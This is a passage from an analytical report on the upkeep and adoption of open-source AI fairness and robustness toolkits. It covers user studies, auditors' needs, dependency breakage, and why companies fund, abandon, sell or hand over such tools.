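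Of the 106 calls, 99 were for measurement. This fits the account but doesn't independently confirm it, because Fairlearn had been steering its users towards measurement for years before the count.

Deng and colleagues observed 11 practitioners trying to use fairness toolkits on a problem the tools didn't fit. All had faced fairness issues at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each received data on about 650 students in Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to decide who needed extra tutoring. In an hour-long interview, the practitioners then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 and tried to apply one of them while thinking aloud.

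Seven participants first framed the task as regression, such as predicting a student's grade. Five of them switched to classification after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. One said that switching made it easier to follow Fairlearn's example notebook. The switch can matter because a school with 30 tutoring places needs to know who is struggling most, and yes-or-no labels don't rank students. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the software.

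Most participants also copied code straight from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason about what the choice of measure or group implied. Copying these examples also means accepting their definition of "fair", which makes it riskier than the copying programmers do all the time, usually without harm. In the loan case, the gap between two groups was 18 points by one measure and zero by another.

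Some problems arose before anyone opened a toolkit. Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive columns. This often fails because other columns can act as proxies for the missing one, which none of the seven considered. A toolkit can reveal the resulting gap between groups, but only if the user has kept the sensitive column and knows to check.

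Eleven first-time users with an hour each are too few to estimate how common these mistakes are. Deng and colleagues also surveyed 56 practitioners online, many of whom skipped questions. Of the 39 who said why they would explore a toolkit, 32 (82%) wanted to learn fairness concepts, which helps explain why tutorials and coursework dominate the code on GitHub. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, and 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest solution available.

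The participants also wanted help explaining results to colleagues who don't write code. Six of the 11 praised a visual dashboard in Fairlearn for this, but the Fairlearn team had stopped developing it by the time the study came out. Users also often ask for guidance on the toolkits' GitHub pages. Das and colleagues analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments from the libraries in their study, and found that users struggled to work out what fairness meant in their case, and also asked about bugs and installation.

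*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 people with programming experience, recruited through the research platform Prolific, to study why people adopt the toolkits. It used a standard model of technology adoption, which estimates how strongly each factor predicts the intention to use a tool, and how strongly intention and other factors predict actual use. A coefficient of 0.5 means that when a factor rises by one standard deviation, the outcome rises by half a standard deviation, with the other factors held constant.

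Expecting a toolkit to help with the job was the strongest predictor of intending to use one (coefficient 0.465), followed by habit (0.323). Habit was also the strongest predictor of reported use. The paper gives that coefficient as 0.543, but its other statistics imply about 0.45. Intention predicted use only weakly (0.161). Ease of use, colleagues' opinions, enjoyment and organisational support had no statistically significant effect.

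The result for habit doesn't establish that habit increases use, because people who use a tool often will naturally report that using it has become a habit. Habit may be a consequence of use rather than its cause, and a survey taken at one time can't show which.

The result for ease of use seems to contradict the interviews, in which ten of the 11 participants said a toolkit must fit easily into their existing work. But expected benefit and ease of use overlapped in the survey data, which makes their effects harder to separate, and people may also think a tool that fits badly won't help them. The finding about expected benefit is probably more useful to toolkit maintainers, because practitioners who don't think a toolkit will help them have little reason to try it, even if it is simple to install.

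### What auditors still lacked

A developer who wants to check a model at least has the model. Outside auditors, such as journalists, regulators and campaign groups, often don't. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI systems and interviewed 35 people who do or support such work at 24 organisations. They used "tool" broadly, to include checklists and statements of principle as well as software. Their catalogue is heavy at two stages of an audit and thin elsewhere:

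| Stage of an audit | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 194 |
| Analysing a model's performance, including fairness | 126 |
| Finding harms to investigate | 45 |
| Collecting data from outside | 43 |
| Campaigning for change | 14 |
| Getting controlled access to models or data | 13 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |

The paper's text gives slightly lower numbers for most stages. The counts for the stages add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several purposes.

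AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn belong to the second row. They need a table of true outcomes, predictions and group membership, and an outside auditor may be unable to obtain any of these. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," one auditor told the researchers. Companies had built three quarters of the tools for controlled access, and auditors worried that a company could choose what to reveal. Other auditors collected data themselves by writing programs to scrape websites, but these broke constantly and took a lot of work to maintain.

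Auditors who had data still wanted clearer standards, including for matters other than fairness, such as privacy and explanations. They also wanted better ways to involve the people a system affects. Ojewale and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and searched in English, so the catalogue and the interviews mainly reflect North America and Europe. Within that range, though, better upkeep of the fairness toolkits would not have solved the lack of data access.

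### Whether use did any good

Toolkits are meant to make decisions fairer, but the studies of use did not measure whether they did. Cannavale and colleagues did not run the projects' code, and they leave it to future work to test whether adding a bias-reducing algorithm changed a project's fairness figures. They cite laboratory comparisons in which researchers applied such algorithms to standard datasets and found trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Such comparisons can show that an algorithm works on a given dataset, but not that a hurried team will choose a suitable one, keep it running and act on the result.

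Claims that these tools are effective sometimes have weaker evidence behind them than it appears. Voria and colleagues write that fairness toolkits "have proven effective in mitigating bias" and cite two studies. Deng and colleagues watched people try the toolkits but did not measure whether anyone's model became fairer. Lee and Singh compared the toolkits with what practitioners said they needed. A direct test would follow similar teams with and without a toolkit and compare the decisions their models made about people. Ojewale and colleagues cite a call by Berman and colleagues for more evaluations of whether such tools work.

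Ojewale and colleagues point to early outside audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scores that fuelled campaigns and sometimes led companies to change their systems. They add that other audits failed to hold anyone to account. Public pressure helped the successful audits bring about change, so the results can't be credited to measurement software alone.

Legal requirements could also create pressure to test AI systems, plausibly by increasing demand from stakeholders. Ojewale and colleagues note that measures including the European Union's Digital Services Act and a New York City law on hiring call for AI audits. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, 22 of 24 respondents said that stakeholder demand mattered when they decided whether to test for fairness, and 21 of 27 would consult legal or regulatory experts about a fairness issue.

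A duty to audit might do less to increase use of the toolkits, because it does not oblige anyone to use a particular package, and a company that needs only the ratio of two selection rates can compute it in a spreadsheet. Auditors in the interviews were also unsure what the new rules required. "What are we auditing for?" asked one from a civil-society group. The download counts above can't show whether New York's law increased use, because each is a single reading. Detecting an effect would take monthly figures from before and after the law came into force, with automated installs removed, and a comparison with packages that the law gave nobody a reason to install.

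## How software dependencies break an unattended tool

A tool can stop working even though nobody has changed its code. A common cause is a *breaking change*, a change to a dependency that makes existing code fail. In *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 97 studies and found that developers make such changes more often to simplify or tidy a package than to add features. Much of the breakage therefore comes from well-maintained packages.

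### How unchanged code stops working

The most visible failure occurs when a tool calls a function that no longer exists. The Python package pandas, which handles tables of data, once computed moving averages with a function called rolling_mean. In version 0.18.0, its developers moved and renamed the feature. A tool that still calls rolling_mean crashes when run with a version of pandas that no longer includes it.

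Whether users see the crash depends on when they installed the tool. Its developers list the allowed versions of each dependency, and an entry such as "pandas 0.17 or later" has no upper limit, so the installer normally picks the newest version. New users therefore get the error right away, but someone who installed the tool years ago doesn't, because they still have the old pandas.

The developers could set an upper limit, such as accepting only versions of a dependency below 2.0. Under *semantic versioning*, the usual convention, a change in the first number (from 1.9 to 2.0) means that existing code may fail, while releases with smaller changes should be compatible. This numbering is not reliable, though. In Maven, the main store of Java packages, about one in five releases numbered as compatible broke a public interface, according to Chen and colleagues.

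Some dependency changes alter a tool's results without causing an error. When the machine-learning package scikit-learn changed a default setting in one of its classifiers, accuracy in one example from the same review rose from 0.05 to 0.82. If an auditor repeated last year's bias test after such a change, retraining the model with the same code, she would get a different model and probably a different gap between groups, with no message to explain why.

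A tool can also fail to install. *The Last Dependency Crusade* (2025) defines a *dependency conflict* as a case in which two or more modules need incompatible versions of the same package. A Python environment, meaning one set of installed packages, normally holds only one version of each. Suppose an old fairness tool needs version 1 of a numerical package and a bank's current modelling software needs version 2. Each works alone, but the bank can't install both in the same environment. The conflict may also be between indirect dependencies, which nobody at the bank chose but other packages require.

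Dependency problems are worse in machine learning than in most fields because many of its libraries need particular versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. *PCREQ* (2025) cites a study by Huang and colleagues of 446 dependency bugs in deep-learning software. Most of the bugs came from constraints between packages, and developers often introduced bugs during setup but discovered them only later. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) attributes 39.5% of the problems with building and importing packages to mismatched versions.

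New versions of Python cause similar trouble. Many packages contain compiled code, which their developers publish as prebuilt files for particular Python versions. An old release often has no file for a later Python version, so the installer must build the package from source and may fail. Current tools also drop support for old Python versions. Fairlearn supports only Python 3.11 and later, so a tool whose dependencies stop at Python 3.8 cannot share an environment with it.

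A user could avoid these problems by never upgrading, but only until someone finds a security hole in one of the old packages. TensorFlow 2.6 contained both security fixes and a few breaking changes, according to Techzine's *TensorFlow splits off Keras and fixes security in v2.6*, so a team that upgraded for the fixes also got the breaking changes.

### Pinning and its price

*Pinning* means naming one exact version of every dependency, so that the installer fetches the same set each time. A pinned tool keeps running as long as the old files and a suitable version of Python remain available. However, it can't be installed in the same environment as current software, and any security holes in the old versions stay unpatched.

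Whether an old tool is still useful in a separate environment depends on what it needs from the model. Fairlearn needs only three columns of data to measure a gap in approval rates, so a bank could run an old copy in its own environment and give it a file of predictions. An attack library such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has to query the model repeatedly, and many attacks also need the model's internal calculations, so the tool and the model usually have to load in the same environment. If the bank built its model in this year's PyTorch and the tool works only with a version from five years ago, the tool may be useless for that model even though it still runs.

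Pinning also works best when somebody records the versions while the tool still works. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) tested reconstructing them afterwards. In the study's baseline environment, 3,171 machine-learning notebooks (26%) reproduced their original results. When the researchers rolled each notebook's packages back to versions from the time of its submission, only 1,487 (12%) did. Some old packages required incompatible versions of others, some prebuilt files had disappeared, and some setups ran past a 30-minute limit. A patient person with one important notebook would probably do better than 12%, but the date of a piece of code is still a poor substitute for a record of its exact versions.

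### How fast the risk adds up

Even a small risk per package becomes large when a tool has many packages. As an illustration, take a tool with 12 dependencies and suppose that each has an independent 10% chance per year of releasing a change that breaks it. Each dependency has a 0.9 chance of causing no trouble in a year, so:

- chance of at least one break in one year: 1 − 0.9^12 = 0.72, or 72%
- chance of at least one break in three years: 1 − 0.9^36 = 0.98, or 98%

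The 10% rate is invented, and the measured rates are mostly for other languages and count breaks per update, not per year. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) cites one study in which 11.7% of dependency updates in npm, the JavaScript package store, were breaking, and another in which only 2.30% of Maven upgrades made the dependent project's own tests fail. The second figure is probably too low, because tests catch only what they cover. If each of the 12 dependencies had one update a year and 2.30% of updates broke the tool, the chance of at least one break would be 24% in a year and 57% in three. The exact rate matters much less over the life of a tool than over a single year.

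Waiting to upgrade a dependency makes the upgrade riskier. In Maven data that Chen and colleagues report, upgrading a dependency to the next version caused a break that affected the dependent project in 4.35% of cases, compared with 11.58% for upgrading straight to the latest version. A maintainer who returns to a tool after three years has to jump to the latest version of every dependency at once.

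The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because the 12 packages share causes of failure. Several may rely on the same numerical package, so one change there can break them all in the same week, and a new Python version can affect every compiled package. If all 12 always broke together, the chance of a break would be only 10% in a year and 27% in three. Shared causes therefore lower the one-year chance below 72%, but they also make many packages break at once, which is harder for a volunteer with a free weekend to handle than a small repair every few months.

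Indirect dependencies raise the risk again, since 12 listed packages may bring in dozens more. In the Maven data, changes in indirect dependencies caused about a fifth of the breaks that affected other projects, more than any other cause. About 61% of the dependent projects used functions from packages they had not listed.

*I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) found that breaking changes in supposedly compatible updates affected about 12% of dependent npm packages. In half of the cases, the dependent package's own developers fixed the problem, most often just by switching to a different version of the dependency. Switching may take only a few minutes, but an unattended tool has nobody to do it.

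### What maintenance records contain

Both studies that counted active tools also searched issues and pull requests for words connected with this kind of work. The robustness study is Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*; the fairness study is by Mim and colleagues. Only the robustness study gives the time taken to close the items for each word:

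| Search term | Fairness tools: mentions | Robustness tools: matching items | Robustness tools: mean days to close | Robustness tools: median days to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | not given | 320 | 54.41 | 4.87 |
| API update | 613 | 0 | – | – |
| Changelog | 543 | 530 | 24.89 | 1.45 |
| Integration | 367 | 57 | 34.96 | 3.61 |
| Library update | 285 | 0 | – | – |
| Refactor | 251 | 77 | 22.67 | 1.15 |
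| Deprecation | 129 | 104 | 22.12 | 2.43 |
| Endpoint | 92 | 10 | 47.86 | 15.08 |
| Backward compatibility | 38 | 16 | 50.56 | 32.75 |

An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions a package offers to other programs. Deprecating a function means marking it for later removal, and refactoring code means reorganising it without changing what it does.

Half of the closed API items took less than five days to close, so the mean of 54 days reflects a minority that stayed open much longer. Items about backward compatibility, which means keeping old code working with a new version, were typically slower, with a median of nearly 33 days based on only 15 closed items.

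Owotogbe and colleagues checked a sample of 120 matches by hand and judged 118 to be about maintenance, so the search was precise. But the counts don't measure how much work the items took. An item can stay open for 50 days because the repair is hard or because the only maintainer is on holiday. One item can also match several terms, so the sum of the rows isn't the number of tasks. Some of the 528 pull requests that mention a changelog may have needed almost no human effort, since bots that propose dependency updates often paste in the changelog of the updated package.

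The two columns of counts aren't comparable either. "API update" appears 613 times in the study by Mim and colleagues and never in the one by Owotogbe and colleagues. Robustness tools surely change their interfaces too, so the difference is probably because Owotogbe and colleagues accepted only the exact phrase and Mim and colleagues searched more loosely.

These records cover only work that somebody did or asked for, which is their worst limitation for explaining why tools die. When a dependency breaks a tool that everyone has abandoned, there may be no issue or pull request to count. The records do support the narrower claim that people who maintain these tools regularly spend time on compatibility. For example, Mim and colleagues note that the developers of Google's ml-fairness-gym moved it to TensorFlow 2.5.

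### When the framework goes out of fashion

Moving from TensorFlow 1 to TensorFlow 2 was a large job. *Characterization and Automatic Update of Deprecated Machine-Learning API Usages* (2020) collected 112 outdated functions and their replacements from several machine-learning libraries, and TensorFlow had the most because of this move. Google included a compatibility module so that old code could still use the old functions, but recommended replacing them immediately.

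By then many researchers were leaving TensorFlow for PyTorch, a rival framework from Facebook. In 2019 most papers at every major AI conference used PyTorch, according to figures from The Gradient cited in Futurum Group's *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow's Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning*. OpenAI (2020) made PyTorch its standard framework in January 2020 and said the switch had cut the time to try an idea in generative modelling from weeks to days.

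The move away from TensorFlow has since reached software that many other tools depend on. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announced that Transformers, a library for running published models that users install more than three million times a day, would drop TensorFlow and keep PyTorch as its only backend. In March 2026 Google limited its work on TensorFlow to fixing bugs and security problems, updating it for new dependencies, and accepting critical fixes from outsiders. In *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, Kuppala and Witcher (2026) recommend Keras 3, PyTorch or Google's newer JAX framework for new work in generative AI.

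Google's new policy also covers TensorFlow Model Analysis, the package behind Fairness Indicators. This may help old tools. A framework that gets only fixes is less likely to change its interface, so code written for it may break less often. But fewer and fewer new models will run on the framework.

TensorFlow Model Remediation depends closely on one framework. Google started the library in 2020 to reduce bias during training. Its first technique, MinDiff, adds a penalty when the model's scores follow different patterns for two groups. VentureBeat's *Google's MinDiff aims to mitigate unfair biases in classifiers* (2020) reported that Google planned a larger library of techniques for different uses. The library eventually held two techniques, the second of which penalises a model for changing its prediction when only a sensitive attribute, such as sex, changes. To use MinDiff, a developer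 wraps a model built in Keras, TensorFlow's simpler interface, and trains the wrapped version. A team that works in PyTorch would have to write its own version of the technique.

Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as archived, with its last change in March 2023 and only 42 stars. The library ran on TensorFlow 2, which Google still maintains, so TensorFlow's decline is not a clear explanation for the archiving. Low demand or a staffing decision would explain it equally well, and the repository data can't distinguish between them.

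The framework is a more convincing explanation for what happened to Lucid, a library that draws pictures of what the parts of a neural network respond to. Google released it alongside the article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which showed, for example, how detecting a floppy ear raised a network's confidence that a photograph was of a Labrador retriever. Lucid later became associated with OpenAI's Clarity team as well. With 4,683 stars, it was far more popular than Model Remediation, but Ecosyste.ms lists it as archived too. It was last changed in February 2023 and still has 85 open issues.

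Lucid never supported TensorFlow 2, and OpenAI had already moved to PyTorch. Outsiders wrote replacements, Luna for TensorFlow 2 and Lucent for PyTorch. Lucent's developers say they "merely adapted the code" from Lucid, so people clearly still wanted the method after the original code had become hard to use. This sequence of events is consistent with Lucid's owners stopping work because of the framework changes, but doesn't prove it.

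### From tables to free text

A tool can have up-to-date dependencies and still not fit the models that people now build. Most early fairness tools were written for models with two functions, fit() and predict(). fit() learns from a table with one row per person and a column for the right answer. predict() returns one value for each new row, such as 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". The selection rate is then the share of 1s in each group.

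When a language model writes a reference letter, it returns several paragraphs, with no yes-or-no decisions to count. The Fairlearn project says it has "not (yet) looked at" image or text data, though its measures work on any classifier's output. If a bank asks a language model for a plain yes or no on each application, Fairlearn can still compare the groups. Reducing the bias is harder because some of Fairlearn's algorithms retrain the model several times, which is quick for a small credit model but impossible if the bank rents a language model it cannot retrain.

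Free text has to be labeled first. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 texts about each of two groups, and a toxicity classifier flags 30 texts about group A and 50 about group B. The rates are 3% and 5%, so the same arithmetic as before gives a difference of 2 percentage points and a ratio of 0.6. But the result now depends on the classifier. If 30 texts about each group were really toxic, and the classifier also wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless texts about group B, that error alone would produce almost the whole gap.

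Owotogbe and colleagues found that only 3 of their 28 robustness tools (10.7%) target language models, against 13 for deep-learning models in general. Tools that do cover language models seem to attract effort. Mim and colleagues saw activity surge in 2023 and 2024 at two tools for testing these models, LangTest and Microsoft's SafeNLP, just as the models became popular. The timing suggests a link, but two tools are limited evidence.

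### A dependent that left

Guardian AI, an open-source package from Oracle that includes fairness tests, first appeared in October 2023 and used some of AI Fairness 360's measures. On 22 April 2024, Oracle replaced the rate-based measures with its own code. Oracle's *Release Notes* cite better running times as the reason. AI Fairness 360 had published a release only two weeks earlier, so Oracle wasn't replacing code from an abandoned project.

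The change still illustrates how a tool can lose its dependents. A company that finds the original slow or awkward can quickly write its own version of such simple measures. With its own version, Oracle no longer risks AI Fairness 360 breaking those measures, and its engineers have less reason to report bugs in the tool or send improvements. If enough dependents do the same, fewer people may be left to notice or repair the next break. One departure doesn't show that this has happened to AI Fairness 360.

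Oracle has since upgraded a library its tool depends on and added tests for language models, both updates that an unattended tool misses. The library upgrade, to scikit-learn 1.5.0, is the only change Oracle lists for the November 2024 release. The tests, added in March 2025, measure whether a language model writes more toxic text about one group of people than about another.

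## Why companies start and stop paying for a tool

Repairing a tool when its dependencies change takes staff time. For most of the nine tools, the company that released the tool provided that time, at least at first. Companies give such software away for several reasons, and the benefits arrive at different times, so some of these reasons make a company much more likely than others to keep paying.

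A company gets most of the reputation, recruits and research credit from a tool soon after releasing it. A launch gets press coverage whether or not anyone fixes bugs three years later, and published code can attract job applicants and readers for a paper without much further work. Researchers get credit for the paper even if nobody turns its code into a dependable tool. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, Besmira Nushi, a researcher who worked on the Responsible AI Toolbox, describes how much more a team has to do before data scientists can use a paper's code. She adds that some research ideas are "so fancy that they cannot be used in the real world".

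Cloud sales can fund upkeep for longer. According to Nushi and her colleague Mehrnoosh Sameki, customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, asked for ways to explain models, validate them and check their fairness. Customers later asked to use the tools together in one interface, and the research and product teams met weekly for two to three months to design it. A company has a reason to fund a tool for as long as its customers want it or its own engineers need it, but it could maintain a private version and neglect the public one.

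A company may also fund a toolkit in the hope of setting a shared standard. It gains if auditors and customers get used to measuring bias the way its toolkit does, but only if outsiders adopt the toolkit. Competitors may hesitate to build on a rival's software, so a company with this motive may have more reason to give up control of the tool than to fund it indefinitely.

Nushi and Sameki say they favor releasing the tools openly because free tools help people learn and teach, outside contributors add "quality, longevity, and excitement", and code that works on any platform spreads further. Sameki calls trust the main reason, since she thinks nobody would trust a closed algorithm for reducing bias. Trust is a good argument for publishing the code but a weaker one for maintaining it, because people can still inspect code that nobody has updated for years. It is a stronger argument for updates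 if the company's product runs newer code than the public can see.

### Publicity and internal use

Critics of corporate AI ethics use "ethics washing" to mean efforts that improve a company's image more than its products. A fairness toolkit is open to this charge because a company asked about its own models can point to the toolkit without publishing the toolkit's results on them. Companies also left support periods out of the launch posts, which fits the charge.

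The main reply is that the companies used some of the tools themselves. TensorFlow's page for Fairness Indicators describes the tool as "actively used internally by many of our products" and says Google needs software that works on systems with a billion users. But the page is undated and doesn't name the products. It also says support for Keras models is "coming soon", so the statement probably dates from around the tool's launch and is weak evidence that Google uses the tool today.

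The charge and the reply can both be true, since a tool can help engineers and the press office at once. But work on Fairness Indicators, the What-If Tool and the Responsible AI Toolbox continued for some time after launch, which would be surprising if publicity were the only purpose.

### Fairness Indicators

The parent package of Fairness Indicators, TensorFlow Model Analysis, is part of TensorFlow Extended (TFX), which PyPI's *TFX* describes as a "Google-production-scale" machine-learning platform. The platform's maintainers have reasons unrelated to fairness to keep TensorFlow Model Analysis working.

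Fairness Indicators needs regular maintenance of its own. Version 0.47.0 works only with TensorFlow 2.16, so anyone who wants to use a later TensorFlow needs a new release. The release notes for version 0.44.0 list no new features, only new limits on which versions of other packages it works with, though version 0.47.0 added some fairness measures. By April 2025, Ecosyste.ms had counted 321 commits by 36 people, a modest total for more than five years.

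The parent package has slowed down a lot. The table gives its releases per year from piwheels' *tensorflow-model-analysis*, next to those of the package that Azure uses for responsible AI, from piwheels' *azureml-responsibleai*:

| Year | TensorFlow Model Analysis | Azure's responsible-AI package |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13 | 7 (from June) |
| 2022 | 8 | 11 |
| 2023 | 2 | 6 |
| 2024 | 3 | 5 |
| 2025 | 1 | 2 |

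Both companies went from releasing every month or two to releasing once or twice a year, though they were presumably still using or selling the software. Fewer releases don't necessarily mean less work, since a team can put more changes into each one.

Google released only one version of TensorFlow Model Analysis in 2025, on 23 June. PyPI's *TensorFlow Model Analysis* page still listed it as the latest in May 2026, and a user who checked then could reasonably have thought the package was finished. Version 0.52.0 came out in June 2026, the same month as a new version of the whole platform, TFX. The notes in *TFX 1.21.0 Release* describe a fallback for a missing component and changes to how developers build the software, but list nothing for people who write machine-learning pipelines. TensorFlow Model Analysis, the fairness tool's parent, therefore probably got its new version as part of general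 upkeep of the platform.

### The What-If Tool

Google worked on the What-If Tool for about three years. The tool's public forum, Google Groups' *What-If Tool*, has announcements of four numbered versions between October 2019 and June 2020. Version 1.8.0, released in January 2021, could handle ten times as many data points as before. The last release was a small update in October 2021.

The team also tried to attract outside contributors. It moved the tool's code from the repository for TensorBoard, TensorFlow's visual front end, to a separate one, and in May 2020 James Wexler of Google posted an invitation to help improve the tool. A user who asked how to contribute in September 2021 was told that there was no documentation on how to do so. In November 2022 a Google employee told another user, "We have no plans to add new features such as this." Google staff were still answering questions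 in October 2023, two years after the last release.

Low demand may have been part of the problem. The forum has only 42 conversations, and Mim and colleagues found that the tool gained stars quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The repository last changed in September 2024 and has 90 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool*.

Meanwhile, the same group at Google had a newer tool, the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Wexler co-introduced in a 2020 paper. LIT also lets users explore a model's behaviour interactively, but the group designed it for language models first. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *responsible-ai-toolbox* listed LIT among similar projects and showed that it had received an update within the past week. Google thus seems to have kept paying for this kind of work but moved the effort to another tool. That helps people who study language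 models, but not a bank that uses the What-If Tool in its loan-approval process.

### Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox

The Toolbox has the clearest commercial history of the three. Microsoft introduced the Toolbox's main component, the Responsible AI dashboard, in December 2021. According to *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning* (Minsoo, 2022), the Azure version became generally available on 10 November 2022, meaning that Microsoft considered it ready for ordinary customers.

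Developers merged 637 pull requests in 2022, the year when Microsoft was preparing the Azure product. That is about a third of the 1,946 that RepositoryStats' *microsoft / responsible-ai-toolbox* counted over the project's life up to January 2025. The timing suggests that the product launch drove much of the work, although the count doesn't separate large changes from small ones or contributions by Microsoft's employees from those by outsiders.

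The Toolbox's 42nd and latest release, 0.36.0, came out on 8 July 2024. DepScope's *raiwidgets* still listed it as current in May 2026, with 1,686 downloads a week. Fairlearn, one of the tools in the Toolbox, has had four releases since then, including one in June 2026.

Whether the repository counts as active depends on the date of the check. Good First Issue's *microsoft/responsible-ai-toolbox*, updated in December 2025, lists the last change as 7 February 2025, which would make the project inactive by the six-month test. In May 2026, SourcePulse recorded a commit from about four weeks earlier, which would make it active again, but only one pull request and one new issue in 30 days. A companion library for reducing the problems that the dashboard finds had its last commit about a year before February 2025, according to RepositoryStats' *microsoft / responsible-ai-toolbox-mitigations*.

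The Azure dashboard outlasted the public releases. In March 2025 Microsoft removed an older tab with explanations of models, and a customer complained that his charts had disappeared. A Microsoft moderator replied that the company had announced the change 18 months earlier and told him to move to the Responsible AI dashboard (Smith, 2025, *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*). In December 2025 the dashboard's documentation carried no retirement notice. It directed customers who wanted to examine image or text models to the open-source Toolbox, which had gone 17 months without a release. Azure's own package had another release in February 2026.

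The dashboard itself is limited to an older kind of model. It takes data in tables, works only with models in the style of scikit-learn and displays up to 5,000 data points. Microsoft has since put its effort into other tools. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) presents three open-source projects in its passage on evaluation and attacks:

- ASSERT, from June 2026, turns written rules for an AI agent into tests.
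- RAMPART, from May 2026, lets developers rerun attacks on an agent after every code change.
- PyRIT, an earlier project, helps testers attack generative models.

The passage doesn't mention the Toolbox. Microsoft is still releasing free tools, then, but for the systems its customers are now buying.

### Internal use as a cause of survival

People at Google used both Fairness Indicators, which survived, and the What-If Tool, which did not, so internal use alone doesn't explain the difference. Wexler's 2018 launch post reported that Google had tested the What-If Tool with internal teams and that one of them had used it to find a bug in its model. Those teams were trying out a new tool, though, which is much less than depending on it every week.

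The tools also differed in how tightly they were connected to other software. Fairness Indicators gets new versions of its parent package as long as Google maintains TFX, even if no fairness team asks for them. The What-If Tool had its own repository and interface, and after it moved out of TensorBoard, fewer people had a reason to fix it while working on something else. Demand, the shift to language models and the plans of a few employees could also explain the difference. Three tools are too few to separate these causes, especially since the information about internal use comes from the companies and nobody outside can check it.

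Three cases are enough, however, to show that a company's need for a tool does not guarantee regular public releases. Microsoft still offered a dashboard to paying customers in December 2025, but by then the Toolbox had gone well over a year without a public release. Testing how much a company's need helps would require a larger set of tools, a record of which ones the companies ran in production, and several years of follow-up. The test would also have to treat a tool's private copy and public version separately, because outsiders can use only the public version.

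### Cuts to responsible-AI teams

Several companies cut or broke up responsible-AI teams in 2022 and 2023. Twitter laid off nearly all of its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team in November 2022. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020 and roughly seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI work.

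The dates and statements don't support these cuts as an explanation for neglect among the nine tools here. None of the nine came from Twitter or Meta. The Toolbox came from Microsoft Research, the Azure Machine Learning team and people attached to Aether, Microsoft's advisory body on AI ethics. Nushi and Sameki don't mention the ethics and society team in their account of the Toolbox's origins. Toolbox releases also continued for 16 months after that team ended.

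The cuts may still have had indirect effects. A team that advises product groups on ethics can create demand for fairness tools inside a company, so fewer people may have asked for them after the cuts. Showing this would require records of internal requests or a statement from someone who set the budget.

### When a dominant company withdraws

The best evidence on companies leaving open-source projects comes from OpenStack, a system for running cloud services that hundreds of companies have helped to write. *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) analysed the commits behind 18 versions and found that about 12% of the companies contributing to one version had left by the next. In later versions, more companies left than joined.

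OpenStack releases two versions a year. If every company had the same 12% chance of leaving at each release, 60% would remain after two years (0.88^4) and 28% after five (0.88^10). In practice, companies that contributed more were more likely to stay, so the firms a project depends on most are less likely to leave than these figures imply.

The researchers also surveyed developers about why companies left. The most common reasons were that the company had achieved its own goals or had failed to achieve them. Companies that release responsible-AI tools could easily leave for the same reasons. For example, a company that wanted its cloud customers to have a fairness dashboard has less to do once the dashboard works, and less reason to continue if few customers use it.

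*Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (Zhang, Stol and colleagues, 2022) found that one company did most of the work in over 73% of OpenStack's repositories, and that these projects were less likely to survive. Dominance may cause a project to fail, because other contributors lose interest when one firm makes all the decisions, and nobody is left when that firm leaves. But it can also be a symptom of failure, since in one pattern the study describes, a company becomes dominant only because it is the last one still contributing.

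Most of the nine responsible-AI tools began with one company doing nearly all the work, so they were vulnerable to that company's withdrawal from the start. They also lacked OpenStack's main protection, a large number of other firms whose businesses rely on the same code, so the OpenStack percentages can't be applied to them. I would expect a withdrawal to damage a small toolkit more than it damaged OpenStack, but no study of responsible-AI tools has measured this.

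### Acquisitions

A tool can also lose its funding when its maker succeeds and is acquired. This risk has grown with the market for products that test and monitor AI models. The acquirers include companies whose models these products test.

Neptune sold software that records what happens during model training, so researchers can compare runs and notice problems. OpenAI agreed to buy it in December 2025. Neptune then announced it would close its service to outside customers in early March 2026, which gave them about three months to export their records and find a replacement. Customers of Humanloop, a platform for evaluating applications built on language models, had less time. Its team joined Anthropic in August 2025, and the platform closed that September.

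Both were mainly hosted services, which run on the vendor's computers and stop when the vendor switches them off. Promptfoo's central program, by contrast, is open source. Developers use it to compare the answers of different models and to attack their own applications before release. When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, the two companies said the open-source version would continue.

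Promptfoo's permissive licence protects users from a sudden shutdown, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep paying for updates. The sale also creates a conflict of interest, because people use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. Outsiders can read the public code and would have a fair chance of noticing a biased test, but they would find it much harder to notice if support for a rival's models were updated more slowly.

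## What happens when a company hands a tool over

A company that no longer wants to run a tool alone can pass control to a foundation, to maintainers from several organisations, or to volunteers. IBM, Microsoft and Google each tried one of these with tools from the original nine. IBM gave three toolkits to one foundation in 2020, and two have since stalled. Microsoft passed Fairlearn to maintainers from several organisations, and it still gets regular releases. Google's Model Card Toolkit stopped changing less than a year after Google called for volunteers.

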